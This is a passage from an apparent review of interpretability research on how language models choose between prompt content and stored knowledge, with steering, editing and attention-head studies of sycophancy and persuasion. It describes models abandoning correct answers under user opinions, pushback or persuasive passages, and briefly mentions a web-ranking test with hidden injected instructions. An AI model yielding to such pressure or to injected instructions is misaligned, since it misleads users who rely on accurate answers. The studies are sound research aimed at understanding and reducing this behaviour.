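In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the inference by editing weights. They repeated the noise-and-restore experiment of Meng and colleagues on 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, measuring how much each layer's MLPs helped to recover each fact. They then applied ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of a single MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

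If the inference held, ROME would work best at the layers that mattered most for recovering the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the layer's importance for recovering a fact and ROME's success in editing it was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%.

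ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so this test had little variation to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and other goals, such as making the model forget a fact. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the restoration results never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

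Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute. On this view, the layers that carry a fact need not be the ones where an edit changes it best. Localisation did help identify which token to edit, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name, where Meng and colleagues had found the largest effects, than at other tokens.

### An old answer, a new answer and a date

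Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found a similar gap when they edited activations for questions whose answers had changed. A model may have learned both that Obermann ran Deutsche Telekom and that Höttges replaced him in 2014. It may favour the older name when asked who the CEO is, but the newer one if the question begins "As of 2015".

Here two stored facts conflict. The date is a cue about which fact to use, and the prompt states neither answer. A model may not resolve this conflict at the same depth as one between "London" in the prompt and "Paris" in memory.

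From 8,746 such changes of officeholder, Hossain and colleagues selected the cases where each of four base models, which have had no chat training, favoured the old name when the prompt had no date and the new name when it had one. They then copied the final token's vector from the dated run into the undated run, one layer at a time. This changed the preference in 72% to 85% of cases at the best layer, and in almost none below a relative depth of about 0.6.

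They then built a steering direction by averaging the difference between dated and undated vectors at the best transplant layer. They added it at that layer and, in a separate test, at layer 2 or 3, where transplants changed at most 9% of answers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the newer name became the more probable one. The steering results come from questions about organisations and places that were not used to build the direction.

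| Model | Layers where transplants work about equally well | Best transplant | Steering at best transplant layer | Steering at layer 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 to 27 | 72.3 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 to 27 | 85.1 | 53.8 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 to 31 | 82.4 | 32.4 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 to 31 | 81.6 | 35.6 | 35.6 |

The early edit did at least as well in every model, although the difference was statistically significant only in Mistral. In three of the models, steering tended to work worse at layers where transplants worked better, with rank correlations of −0.67, −0.82 and −0.98 across the layers tested. In Llama the correlation was zero, because steering worked about equally well at every layer.

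The best transplant layer was bound to be late, because any transplant of the final token's whole vector works best at late layers. In every model, the effective region extends to the last layer. Transplants become more effective with depth while steering seems to become less effective, which is enough to produce a negative correlation even if neither method tracks where the model chooses.

The early edit's advantage is also less secure than it looks in the table. The two Qwen results come from 32 and 39 cases. In a larger comparison by Hossain and colleagues, which included the cases used to build the direction, the early edit did worse in both Qwen models (45% against 52%, and 45% against 62%) but still did better in Mistral and Llama. Late steering also changed fewer of the answers that were not in conflict.

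The size of the edit may also matter. Residual vectors usually grow as layers add to them, so a vector measured at layer 30 is probably much larger than the vectors at layer 3. At the late layer, the real direction changed 29% to 62% of answers, while random directions of the same length changed 18% to 31%. The gap was small in Mistral, where the real direction changed 29% and random directions changed 24%. The early layer had no matching random test, so some of the early edit's success could come from adding a large vector, whatever its direction.

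A probe at the best transplant layer could barely predict which questions would get an outdated answer, with ranking scores between 0.47 and 0.66 on unseen subjects, where guessing gives 0.5. In every model, putting a date at the start of the question changed more answers (61% to 81%) than steering did. All these figures come from comparing the probabilities of two given names. When the models wrote freely, they often named nobody, and no intervention reliably produced the newer name.

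### Why an early push can be enough

An early edit passes through more layers that can respond to it. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses this to explain a similar pattern in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The experiment steered the sentiment of generated text at three neighbouring layers at a time. Reversing the steering direction changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points at layers 5 to 7, but only 60 points at layers 9 to 11. Probes read sentiment most accurately at layers 8 to 11, where steering was least effective.

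The difference is modest, since steering at the most readable layers still had a large effect. Each group of layers also used its own features, so the groups differed in more than the number of remaining layers.

Two models can also settle on an answer at similar depths but respond very differently to steering. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied maths solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They replayed each solution up to that sign and used the logit lens to find the layer where the written sign had its largest lead over the other. In all five models, this layer was usually in the last quarter of the network.

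Subtracting a direction that favoured the minus sign corrected between 4% and 93% of the errors tested, depending on the model and the type of problem. In Llama-3.3-70B it corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integration problems. In Phi-4 it corrected almost none, because about 15 layers all added to the written sign's lead, which had a median of 17.8 logits. An edit that removes 5 logits would reverse a lead of 4 but leave Phi-4's answer well ahead.

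The same edit turned correct minus signs into wrong plus signs. In Llama, it left all 72 correct plus signs tested unchanged. So the direction controls which sign the model writes, whether or not that sign is right. A source direction could likewise move a model towards the prompt whether the prompt is true or false.

### Swapping values the model produced itself

Steering shows how a model responds to an intervention that a researcher designed. To learn whether the model relies on a direction in normal use, Shih and colleagues swapped the values that occur naturally along that direction in their prompts about purple grass. These prompts present the claim as either definite or an unverified rumour. They estimated an authority direction from prompts in which the claim was true, so that the direction could not simply encode a conflict with memory.

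Ordinary steering along this direction at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B raised the rate at which the model followed rumours from 14% to 76%. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the rate at which it followed definite claims from 90% to 6%.

The swap is the operation that Minder and colleagues used to find their source direction, applied to authority. The researchers gave each low-authority prompt the value along the authority direction from its high-authority counterpart, and did the reverse for the high-authority prompt. They made these swaps at eight layers in a single run, every second layer from 10 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and from 12 to 26 in OLMo-2-7B. Their measure is

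gap closure = (rise in the low-authority rate + fall in the high-authority rate) / original gap

The swap closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo.

At 100% closure the two rates become equal, and at 200% they are completely reversed. Qwen's 68% therefore means that each rate moves toward the other by about a third of the gap, on average. Starting rates of 90% and 14% would become roughly 64% and 40%, so authority would still matter after the swap, but much less than before.

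Swapping along random directions had almost no effect. A stricter control used directions that resembled the natural variation in each model's vectors. The effect in Qwen was seven times that of the strongest of these directions, but in Llama it was only 1.2 times as large, and in OLMo it was barely distinguishable from the control. The evidence that this particular direction carries authority is good for Qwen and much weaker for the other two.

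The direction also transferred poorly between tasks. Shih and colleagues built a second task about what objects are made of, on which directions learned from materials closed 57% of the gap and directions learned from colours closed 9%. On colour questions, directions learned from colours closed 74% of the gap and directions learned from materials closed 21%.

The values themselves transferred much better. When the group kept the material directions but inserted values taken from colour prompts, the swap closed 68% of the material gap. (The match with Qwen's figure for colours is a coincidence.) Average values worked at least as well as values from individual prompts, so little more than a high or low setting seems to be necessary. But researchers have to find the direction again for each task.

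Authority can be read almost perfectly from a layer where changing it has very little effect. In a third experiment, Shih and colleagues learned an authority direction from questions about US states and applied it to questions about countries, then did the reverse. The direction separated high from low authority with ranking scores of 0.995 to 1.000, but swapping values along it at any one of Qwen's 28 layers had an effect of at most 0.014 on countries and 0.038 on states.

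That experiment borrowed a direction from another task and edited only one layer. Either could explain the weak effect, and the group did not try the eight-layer swap on these questions. On colours, authority was most readable in Qwen around layers 18 to 20, a relative depth of about 0.7, and edits were most effective there too, although the main result still needed edits at eight layers.

### Steering with sparse features

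Averaging vectors can mix the choice of source with anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these ingredients. It is a small network trained to rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, chosen from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + b

Each f is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. The term b is a constant offset.

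*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) uses these features to control whether the model answers from the passage or from memory. Its method, SpARE, selects the features whose strength best predicts which source the model will use. To steer towards memory, it subtracts the features associated with the passage and adds those associated with memory, only at the final prompt token. To steer towards the passage, it does the opposite.

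The group chose layers by testing steering on separate questions. They edited layers 13 to 16 of Llama-3-8B, at relative depths of 0.42 to 0.52, and layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma-2-9B, at 0.56 to 0.76. On NQ-Swap, where a false name replaces the right one in each passage, SpARE raised Llama's rate of memory answers from 26.6% to 47.5% and its rate of context answers from 42.7% to 77.7%. Gemma's rate of memory answers rose from 26.3% to 44.1%, and its rate of context answers from 46.0% to 73.8%. Worked examples in the prompt did nearly as well for Llama, raising its rates to 43.7% and 73.4%.

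When the SpARE group edited one layer at a time, edits worked best in the middle layers, where probes also detected a conflict most accurately. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Both studies could be right if finding a direction and applying it have different requirements. SpARE looks for features separately at each layer, so it can only succeed where the model already represents the relevant information. Hossain and colleagues took a direction from a late layer and applied it at an early one, where they might not have been able to find it.

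In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that many of the features SpARE edits have little effect or interfere. In some layers of Gemma-2-9B, steering one well-chosen feature changed more answers than steering SpARE's whole set. Their method strengthens each candidate feature in turn and records which others become stronger. It shortlists the features that many others activate and selects the layer containing the most effective one as the key layer. It then steers 8 to 15 features in that layer and the few layers before it.

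For questions where the model had ignored the passage, the table gives the percentage of answers that matched it after steering with each of the two methods. Macnoise is a second set of altered passages.

| Model | SpARE layers | Key layer | NQ-Swap, SpARE | NQ-Swap, key path | Macnoise, SpARE | Macnoise, key path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13 to 16 | 18 | 68.8 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 63.8 |
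| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 to 16 | 23 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 to 25, 29 to 31 | 28 | 69.5 | 79.3 | 43.0 | 75.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18%, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of those points come from Gemma on Macnoise. They attribute SpARE's low score there to its choice of layers. The settings they took from the original work skip layers 26 to 28, which include the key layer.

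The new method also kept accuracy at 99.2% on no-conflict NQ-Swap questions that Gemma had already answered from the passage, compared with 76.8% under SpARE. These experiments tested only steering towards the passage, so they do not show whether the same layers would be best for restoring answers from memory.

The key layers lie at relative depths of 0.58, 0.74 and 0.68, later than SpARE's layers in both Llama models. The search began at layer 14 in the Llama models and layer 18 in Gemma, so it could not have selected an early layer. When Zhang and colleagues added the direction of Gemma's main feature at earlier layers, the effect was about as strong as at layer 28, Gemma's key layer. This supports the idea that researchers may need a particular layer to find a direction but have more freedom in where to apply it.

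### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit at one layer proves that later layers can respond to it. If random edits of the same size have much less effect, the response depends on the edit's direction as well as its size. Neither result establishes that the unedited model uses that direction to choose between the prompt and its stored knowledge, or that it makes the choice at the edited layer.

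Editing other locations may work just as well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthful answers. It picked 24 single heads at random and searched for the most effective edit to each. Edits to five of them matched the best results, though probes did not detect truthfulness well in any of the five. If edits to several unrelated heads produce the same behaviour, a successful edit to one is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there.

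Editing more directions at once makes success easier, but also weaker evidence of what those directions represent. When Shih and colleagues added a second direction at each of the eight layers, gap closure on new colour questions rose from 65% to 138%, so the high- and low-authority rates crossed over. They then fitted directions to data with shuffled authority labels, and in all 99 attempts two shuffled directions did at least as well as the two real ones. The edit's large effect was therefore not due to the second direction specifically representing authority.

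A precise edit to a model's state may reveal little about how the model produces that state. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a model kept track of a state while applying the rules of one of two mathematical groups. Editing one or two directions was enough to change the stored state for either group. For one group, cutting a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the measured effect on the next step, while for the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%. The choice between the prompt and stored knowledge could likewise be easy to set along one direction even if it depends on many components in the unedited model.

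The natural-value swap in Qwen is better evidence of normal use than ordinary steering, because both the direction and the distance come from the model's own runs. SpARE provides a different kind of support by showing that steering Llama-3-8B towards the passage at layer 15 reproduces, from layer 19 on, the skew in the residual stream that appears when the model follows a passage without steering. If the skew is more than a by-product of using the passage, the edit may set off some of the normal later processing.

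Steering can work at an early layer even if the model chooses later, because the added vector stays in the residual stream until a later layer uses it. The depth at which steering stops working could be more informative. If adding a direction at layer 15 changes which source the model uses, but adding it at layer 25 does not, the layers that use the direction probably lie between the two. To test this, researchers would need to scale the added vector to the size of the residual stream at each layer. Otherwise, a weak effect at a late layer might only mean that the vector was smaller relative to the stream.

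## Sycophancy and persuasion

A user's wrong opinion can mislead a model in much the same way as a false document. Suppose a multiple-choice question has hydrogen as option B and helium, the right answer, as option D, and the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". B is then the context answer, and D is the memory answer if the model picks it when the user offers no opinion. A model that switches from D to B is being sycophantic. Several groups have traced this switch through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so their results can be compared with the depths found for false documents in the same model.

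Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a user's opinion favoring a randomly chosen wrong answer before questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Seven models of similar size chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. That rate includes questions a model would have got wrong anyway, so in some cases the opinion replaced a guess rather than knowledge.

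### How far an opinion resembles a false document

Whether an opinion changes an answer depends on how strongly it pulls and on how firmly the model held the answer before. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure the two separately. With p₀ for probabilities without the opinion and p for probabilities with it,

lead = log p₀(own answer) − log p₀(suggested answer)

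push = lead − [log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)]

If a model gives D a probability of 0.80 and B a probability of 0.04, D's logit is 3.0 higher than B's, and a shift of 2 toward B leaves D ahead. If the probabilities start at 0.50 and 0.25, the difference is only 0.7, and the same shift puts B ahead.

The group tested 13 versions of models from five families, from base models to released assistants. Within one model, the push varied across questions by at most a factor of two or three, while the lead varied much more. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base versions when the question included an opinion, even though the push was no smaller.

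Base models already treat an opinion as a kind of evidence, and they give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in every model family and on four datasets, and the base and released models gave more weight to the same source in 196 of 200 cases. But deference explains only part of the effect. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Similarly, the small Pythia model favoured London even when the prompt denied that London was the capital.

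User opinions differ from false documents in other ways. In the France prompt, the model has to recall "Paris" from its weights, whereas a multiple-choice question lists both helium and hydrogen, and the model only has to pick a letter. Depths measured on such questions may reflect choosing between listed options more than recalling a fact. The speaker also matters in a way that it doesn't in a document. Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe" in all seven models, by 13.6% on average. A user can also object without proposing an answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" This gives the model no context answer to copy, and models handle it differently from a stated opinion.

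### When the user's answer takes the lead

To follow the switch through the layers, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the four answer letters and rescaled the result at each layer. For an option x with logit l(x),

Decision Score(x) = (l(x) − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose options A to D have logits of 2, 5, 1 and 3 at some layer. The lowest is 1 and the highest is 5, so A scores (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25, B scores 1, C scores 0 and D scores (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The user's answer, B, scores higher than the right answer, D.

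The score does not show how large that lead is. Logits of 1.2, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.3 give the same four scores as the first case, but they make B only 1.2 times as probable as D, rather than 7.4 times. A curve of average Decision Scores can therefore show which answer is ahead at each depth, but not by how much.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores with and without an opinion were similar in the early layers and separated around layers 16 to 19, just past the middle of the network. By layer 19, the user's answer scored clearly higher. Wang and colleagues also used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the lens's whole probability distributions differed with and without the opinion. The divergence stayed negligible until later and, according to their text, peaked near layer 23. They infer two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's representations.

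I put little weight on the second stage. One measure covers only four letters and the other covers every word in the vocabulary, so they could separate at different depths even if the opinion had a single effect. The causal test doesn't establish a second stage either. The group transplanted activations at layer 32, which they describe as the peak of the divergence, although they had earlier placed the peak near layer 23. Layer 32 is the model's last layer, so a transplant there changes the answer regardless of the layer at which the model made its choice.

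The paper's title and conclusions describe an override of learned knowledge, but the lens curves suggest a milder effect. When the prompt included an opinion, the right answer never built up a strong lead that later layers could overturn.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

The lens cannot show how the opinion got there, so Chen and colleagues used transplants, with a control that separates the effect of an opinion from the processing involved in answering any question. They used three versions of each question.

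- The plain prompt has no opinion, and the model answers D, helium.
- The opinion prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model answers B, hydrogen.
- The label-swapped prompt has no opinion, but helium now carries the letter B and hydrogen the letter D. The model answers B again, this time correctly.

They transplanted the final token's vector from the plain prompt into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model went back to D. In the label-swapped prompt, recovery stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, where the model retrieves an answer, whatever the reason for it. In the opinion prompt, recovery began to rise around layer 12. Since the label-swapped prompt showed no such early rise, the rise has to come from something that only the opinion prompt contains, not from an early part of answering any question.

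The group then transplanted the output of one attention head at a time. Heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both comparisons (a correlation of 0.85), as expected if they retrieve answers in general. Before layer 17, a few heads had a large effect only in the opinion prompt. Probes could read the user's stated answer from these "opinion heads", but could not read the right answer well in either prompt.

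An opinion head's output seems to be closer to a pointer than to an answer. Chen and colleagues moved head outputs between unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion. If a head had written the answer itself, such as "hydrogen", its output should make that word more probable in any prompt. Outputs from the later retrieval heads had this kind of effect. For opinion heads, the effect was about a fifth as large, so most of what they carry works only in the prompt it came from.

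Transplanting opinion heads removes most of the sycophancy, though it takes more heads in some models than in others. The table also gives the effect of ablating a single head (setting its whole output to zero). Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model | Retrieval begins at layer | Relative depth | Sycophantic answers left after transplanting heads | Best gain from ablating one head | Largest loss without an opinion |
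|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 0.55 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 0.58 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 0.68 | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 | 5.3 |

Ablating a head is cruder than transplanting its output from the plain prompt. A transplant changes only the part of the output that varies with the opinion, while ablation also removes anything else the head does, which explains the loss of accuracy on questions without an opinion. Ablating a small set of Llama's heads together removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion's effect is spread over more heads, so a similar reduction requires ablating more of them. The accuracy figures cover only science, medicine and engineering questions that the model had answered correctly. They don't measure what the heads contribute to other tasks, such as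 following a user's instructions or accepting a correction.

The heads respond to the opinion, not just to a letter. Eight of the ten strongest were the same when Llama answered trivia questions in its own words instead of choosing from options. Eight also matched when the user described the wrong answer without naming it (hydrogen became "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars"), and when the user gave the opinion only after the model had answered. None of the ten behaved like an induction head, a common type of head that copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

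Most of these heads already had this role before chat training. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B as in the chat version. Post-training barely changed the late heads' effects but more than doubled the average effect of the strongest early heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on the recovery scale. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already defer to claims in the prompt, although post-training hardly strengthened that deference in the Llama models they tested.

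Other work has found attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying. Chen and colleagues point out that this work compared correct opinions with incorrect ones, so the heads may track whether an opinion is true rather than the opinion itself.

### How an argument redirects attention

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied passages that argue for a wrong answer, using logic or appeals to credibility or emotion, rather than just stating an opinion. They used 489 four-option questions from an existing benchmark, which supplies nine such passages per question, and told the models to put accuracy before agreement. The passages still changed 30% to 55% of initially correct answers to the intended wrong option. In a second task, models picked the best of four web pages for a search query, and one page contained hidden instructions to rank it first.

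The group then took each component's output from a run without the passage and restored it in the run with the passage. In each model, one or two attention heads had by far the largest effect on factual questions. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the original answer rose when the outputs of these "decision heads" were restored.

| Model | Decision heads | Relative depth | Factual questions | Choosing a web page |
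|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 0.55 | 47.4 | 32.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 0.58 | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 0.62 | 65.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 24, heads 29 and 31 | 0.69 | 79.7 | 47.6 |

In Llama-3, the next most influential head on factual questions recovered only 12 points. The ranking is less clear for web pages, where a different head in Gemma, one layer earlier, had a slightly larger effect.

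A decision head copies the option it attends to rather than weighing the evidence. When Sun and colleagues restored only the attention pattern that Llama's head had without the passage, the right answer gained 42.1 points, nearly as much as from restoring the head's full output. The head's outputs fall into four clusters, one per option, which form the corners of a triangular pyramid. The output moves from the right answer's corner to the wrong answer's if persuasion succeeds, and otherwise stays where it is. The pyramid is less remarkable than it looks, because any four equally distinct points form one. The clean jump between corners may also be partly due to the choice of examples, which left out answers that were nearly tied.

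What, then, determines where the head attends? Its attention to an option depends on how well a vector computed from the final token, the query, matches a vector computed from the option's own tokens, the key. Sun and colleagues found that a single direction on each side approximates this match:

attention score of option j = c × q × k(j)

Here c is a positive constant, q measures how strongly the final token activates the head, and k(j) is option j's value along what the group calls the routing feature. Suppose c × q = 2, the right answer has a routing value of 1.5, and the wrong one has 0.5. Their scores are 3 and 1, so the head attends to the right answer about 7.4 times as much as to the wrong one. If the passage swaps the two routing values, the head favors the wrong answer by the same ratio. A larger q increases this ratio but cannot change which option gets more attention.

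Setting the routing feature by hand confirmed its role. Raising it for any chosen option made all four models pick that option more often, and random directions had almost no effect.

The feature comes from shallower heads. To find them, the group replaced persuasive keywords, such as "Nigeria" in an argument for that answer, with anonymous stand-ins. They then swapped attention outputs at the option tokens between the two versions, one layer at a time. Only a few layers mattered, generally several layers below the decision heads. The heads there attended mainly to the keywords and the punctuation beside them. Holding the decision heads' attention fixed during the swaps removed most of the effect on the answer, so the argument acts largely by changing where the decision heads attend.

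This account suggests a small repair. Each decision head computes its keys with a matrix W, and the repair adds a correction built from only two learned features of the token's vector h:

new key = Wh + B(Aᵀh)

With the rest of the model frozen, the correction raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and kept about 95% to 96% of the original answers when there was no passage. It was less selective on web pages. The models chose the page with the hidden instructions 29 to 47 points less often, but also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when no page contained such instructions.

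These findings all depend on questions with lettered options. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an attention head that copies the letter it attends to may have no equivalent when a model answers in its own words.

### Late override or early registration?

Wang and colleagues describe sycophancy as a late override, while Chen and colleagues describe an opinion that registers early and biases what follows. Their measurements agree more closely than these descriptions suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, both groups see the competing answers separate just past the middle of the network. The main decision head in the closely related Llama-3-8B is in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues place the start of answer retrieval. As the two groups describe, the user's answer becomes visible late and the opinion arrives earlier.

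The two accounts conflict only if "override" means that late layers bring in the opinion for the first time. If they did, transplanting an opinion-free vector at layer 14 would barely reduce sycophancy, because the layers above could still read the opinion from the prompt. But such transplants reduce sycophancy from about layer 12, and restoring four early heads removes most of it.

The opinion's early arrival doesn't show that the model chooses its answer early. Llama adopted at least one of the three possible wrong opinions on only 32.8% of the questions it reliably answered correctly, and Chen and colleagues ran their transplants only on questions where it did so. The opinion heads may carry an opinion just as strongly when the model doesn't adopt it. A comparison with those cases would show whether layers 12 to 16 determine the answer or only supply the opinion as one input to it. Sun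 and colleagues included failed attempts at persuasion, and the output of the decision head distinguishes them from successful ones. On present evidence, that head, at layer 17, is a better candidate for where the answer is determined, at least for lettered options.

Minder and colleagues used the same layers, 12 to 16, to switch a fine-tuned version of the same model between relying on its context and relying on its memory. Their prompts used an instruction as the cue instead of an opinion. This match suggests that several kinds of cue about whom to believe reach the final token at this depth, but nobody has checked whether the same attention heads carry them.

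The two causal studies differ on which tokens carry the influence. Chen and colleagues find the effect of the opinion at the final token, which supplies the query. Sun and colleagues find the effect of persuasion at the option tokens, which supply the keys, and in their approximation the query cannot change which option wins. Both routes may exist. "I believe the answer is (B)" already identifies an option, so a pointer at the final token may be enough, whereas the model first has to connect a passage about Nigeria to the option that mentions it. Restoring single heads in layers 14 and 15 of Llama-3 also recovered 6 to 9 points under persuasion, so a smaller part of the effect may bypass the option tokens.

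The difference matters when identifying the layer at which an argument influences the model. A transplant at the final token below layer 17 would leave the altered option tokens in place for the decision head to read, so it could place the argument's effect several layers too late. The same problem arises with the false statements about named buildings that Paraselli and colleagues studied.

### Pushback that names no answer

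When a user only says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they give the model no rival answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with Llama's own correct answer already in the conversation. Only four of the ten strongest early heads were also in the top ten when the user proposed a specific alternative, and effects across all early heads were only weakly correlated between the two settings (0.27). Some heads reduced sycophancy in one setting and increased it in the other.

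Probes could read the model's original, correct answer from several of the heads specific to pushback. Restoring these heads to their earlier state helped bring that answer back, so Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress it. The inference is reasonable, though a probe cannot show what a head does with an answer it encodes. Mistral also used largely different heads for the two kinds of pressure. Gemma-2-9B changed its answer under bare pushback only 0.8% of the time, which left just 12 usable examples.

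Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, looked for the same kind of reversal in two smaller models, using probes and steering on TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. In Gemma-3-4B, probes on the residual stream distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, a little below the middle. The example dialogues include the model's second reply, which tends to open with an apology when the model gives way, so the probe may partly be detecting apologies. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, so the peak at layer 15 is weak evidence of where the reversal happens.

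Steering distinguishes the components better. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after the challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe directions in the residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Probe directions in MLPs | 43.9 | 44.4 |
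| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

Only steering the attention heads gave a clear improvement in both models. In Llama, steering the residual stream or the MLPs did no better than adding random directions to attention heads. The useful heads were few and mostly in the middle layers, and they attended strongly to the user's doubt and the model's apology. This agrees with the other studies that attention heads play the main role. However, Genadi and colleagues chose the heads by probe accuracy and steered many at once, so they do not identify a layer where the model gives in to the user.

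Resistance to pushback also differs from truthfulness. When the group steered Gemma along a direction that earlier work had linked to truthful answers, accuracy improved both before and after the challenge, but the model gave up correct answers about as often as it did without steering. The two sets of directions had a slightly negative average similarity (−0.22) and shared about a third of their top 32 heads.

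Yielding to bare pushback also has a different origin from deferring to a stated claim. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, while released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the fifth of questions where their lead was smallest. A reply that named an alternative changed 61% to 100% of post-trained models' correct answers, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. In several models a large lead made little difference, and every post-trained version of OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers. If the reply had simply added to the evidence for the alternative, it would have overturned weakly held answers far more often than firm ones.

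One explanation is that post-training teaches a model to respond to someone, which itself encourages agreement. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, used sparse autoencoders to find features that become active when a prompt addresses the model as a conversation partner rather than giving it text to continue. Removing the corresponding directions usually made both base and post-trained models worse at working out who was speaking to whom in a group chat.

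Strengthening or weakening these features changed sycophancy in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and 54 of 60 for that of Llama-3.1-8B. In the base models, this happened in 0 of 32 comparisons for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama. However, the group tuned the steering strength separately for each model and often used much larger values in the chat models. A further test applied the same base-model feature to both versions and again found a larger effect after post-training, which makes the conclusion more secure.

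These results do not show at what depth the effect occurs. The chosen features were in layers 9 and 20 of Gemma's chat version and layer 23 of Llama's, but ready-made autoencoders existed for only three of Gemma's layers and seven of Llama's. The group also selected layers by their importance for recognising who is being addressed, not for sycophancy.

The two studies differ on how much base models give way. In *No Matter Who You Are*, base Gemma-2-9B abandoned 58% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?", compared with 75% for the chat version. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 48% and 72%. Those base models answered in free text after a prompt designed to make them behave like assistants, while Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities of answer letters. Both studies find that post-training increases capitulation, but how much of the capitulation comes from post-training depends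 on the test.

### Deferring to a source and deferring to a user

The source of a claim may matter as much as its content. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, attributed the same wrong answer either to a verified source ("According to the verified source, the answer is") or to the user ("I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is"). The verified source changed 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, and it was more persuasive than the user in most of them.

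In four of the five open models, the researchers built one direction from prompts containing the source's claim and another from prompts containing the user's claim, then removed one direction at a time. If a single mechanism produced both kinds of deference, removing either direction should reduce both. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often models followed the wrong answer.

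| Model and layer | Direction removed | Claim from a source | Claim from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, layer 5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, layer 5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 16 | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 16 | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, layer 22 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, layer 22 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The separation is clear in Qwen and GPT-OSS but only one-way in OLMo-3.1. In OLMo-3.1, removing the user direction did not change deference to sources, but removing the source direction reduced deference to users at least as much as removing the user direction did.

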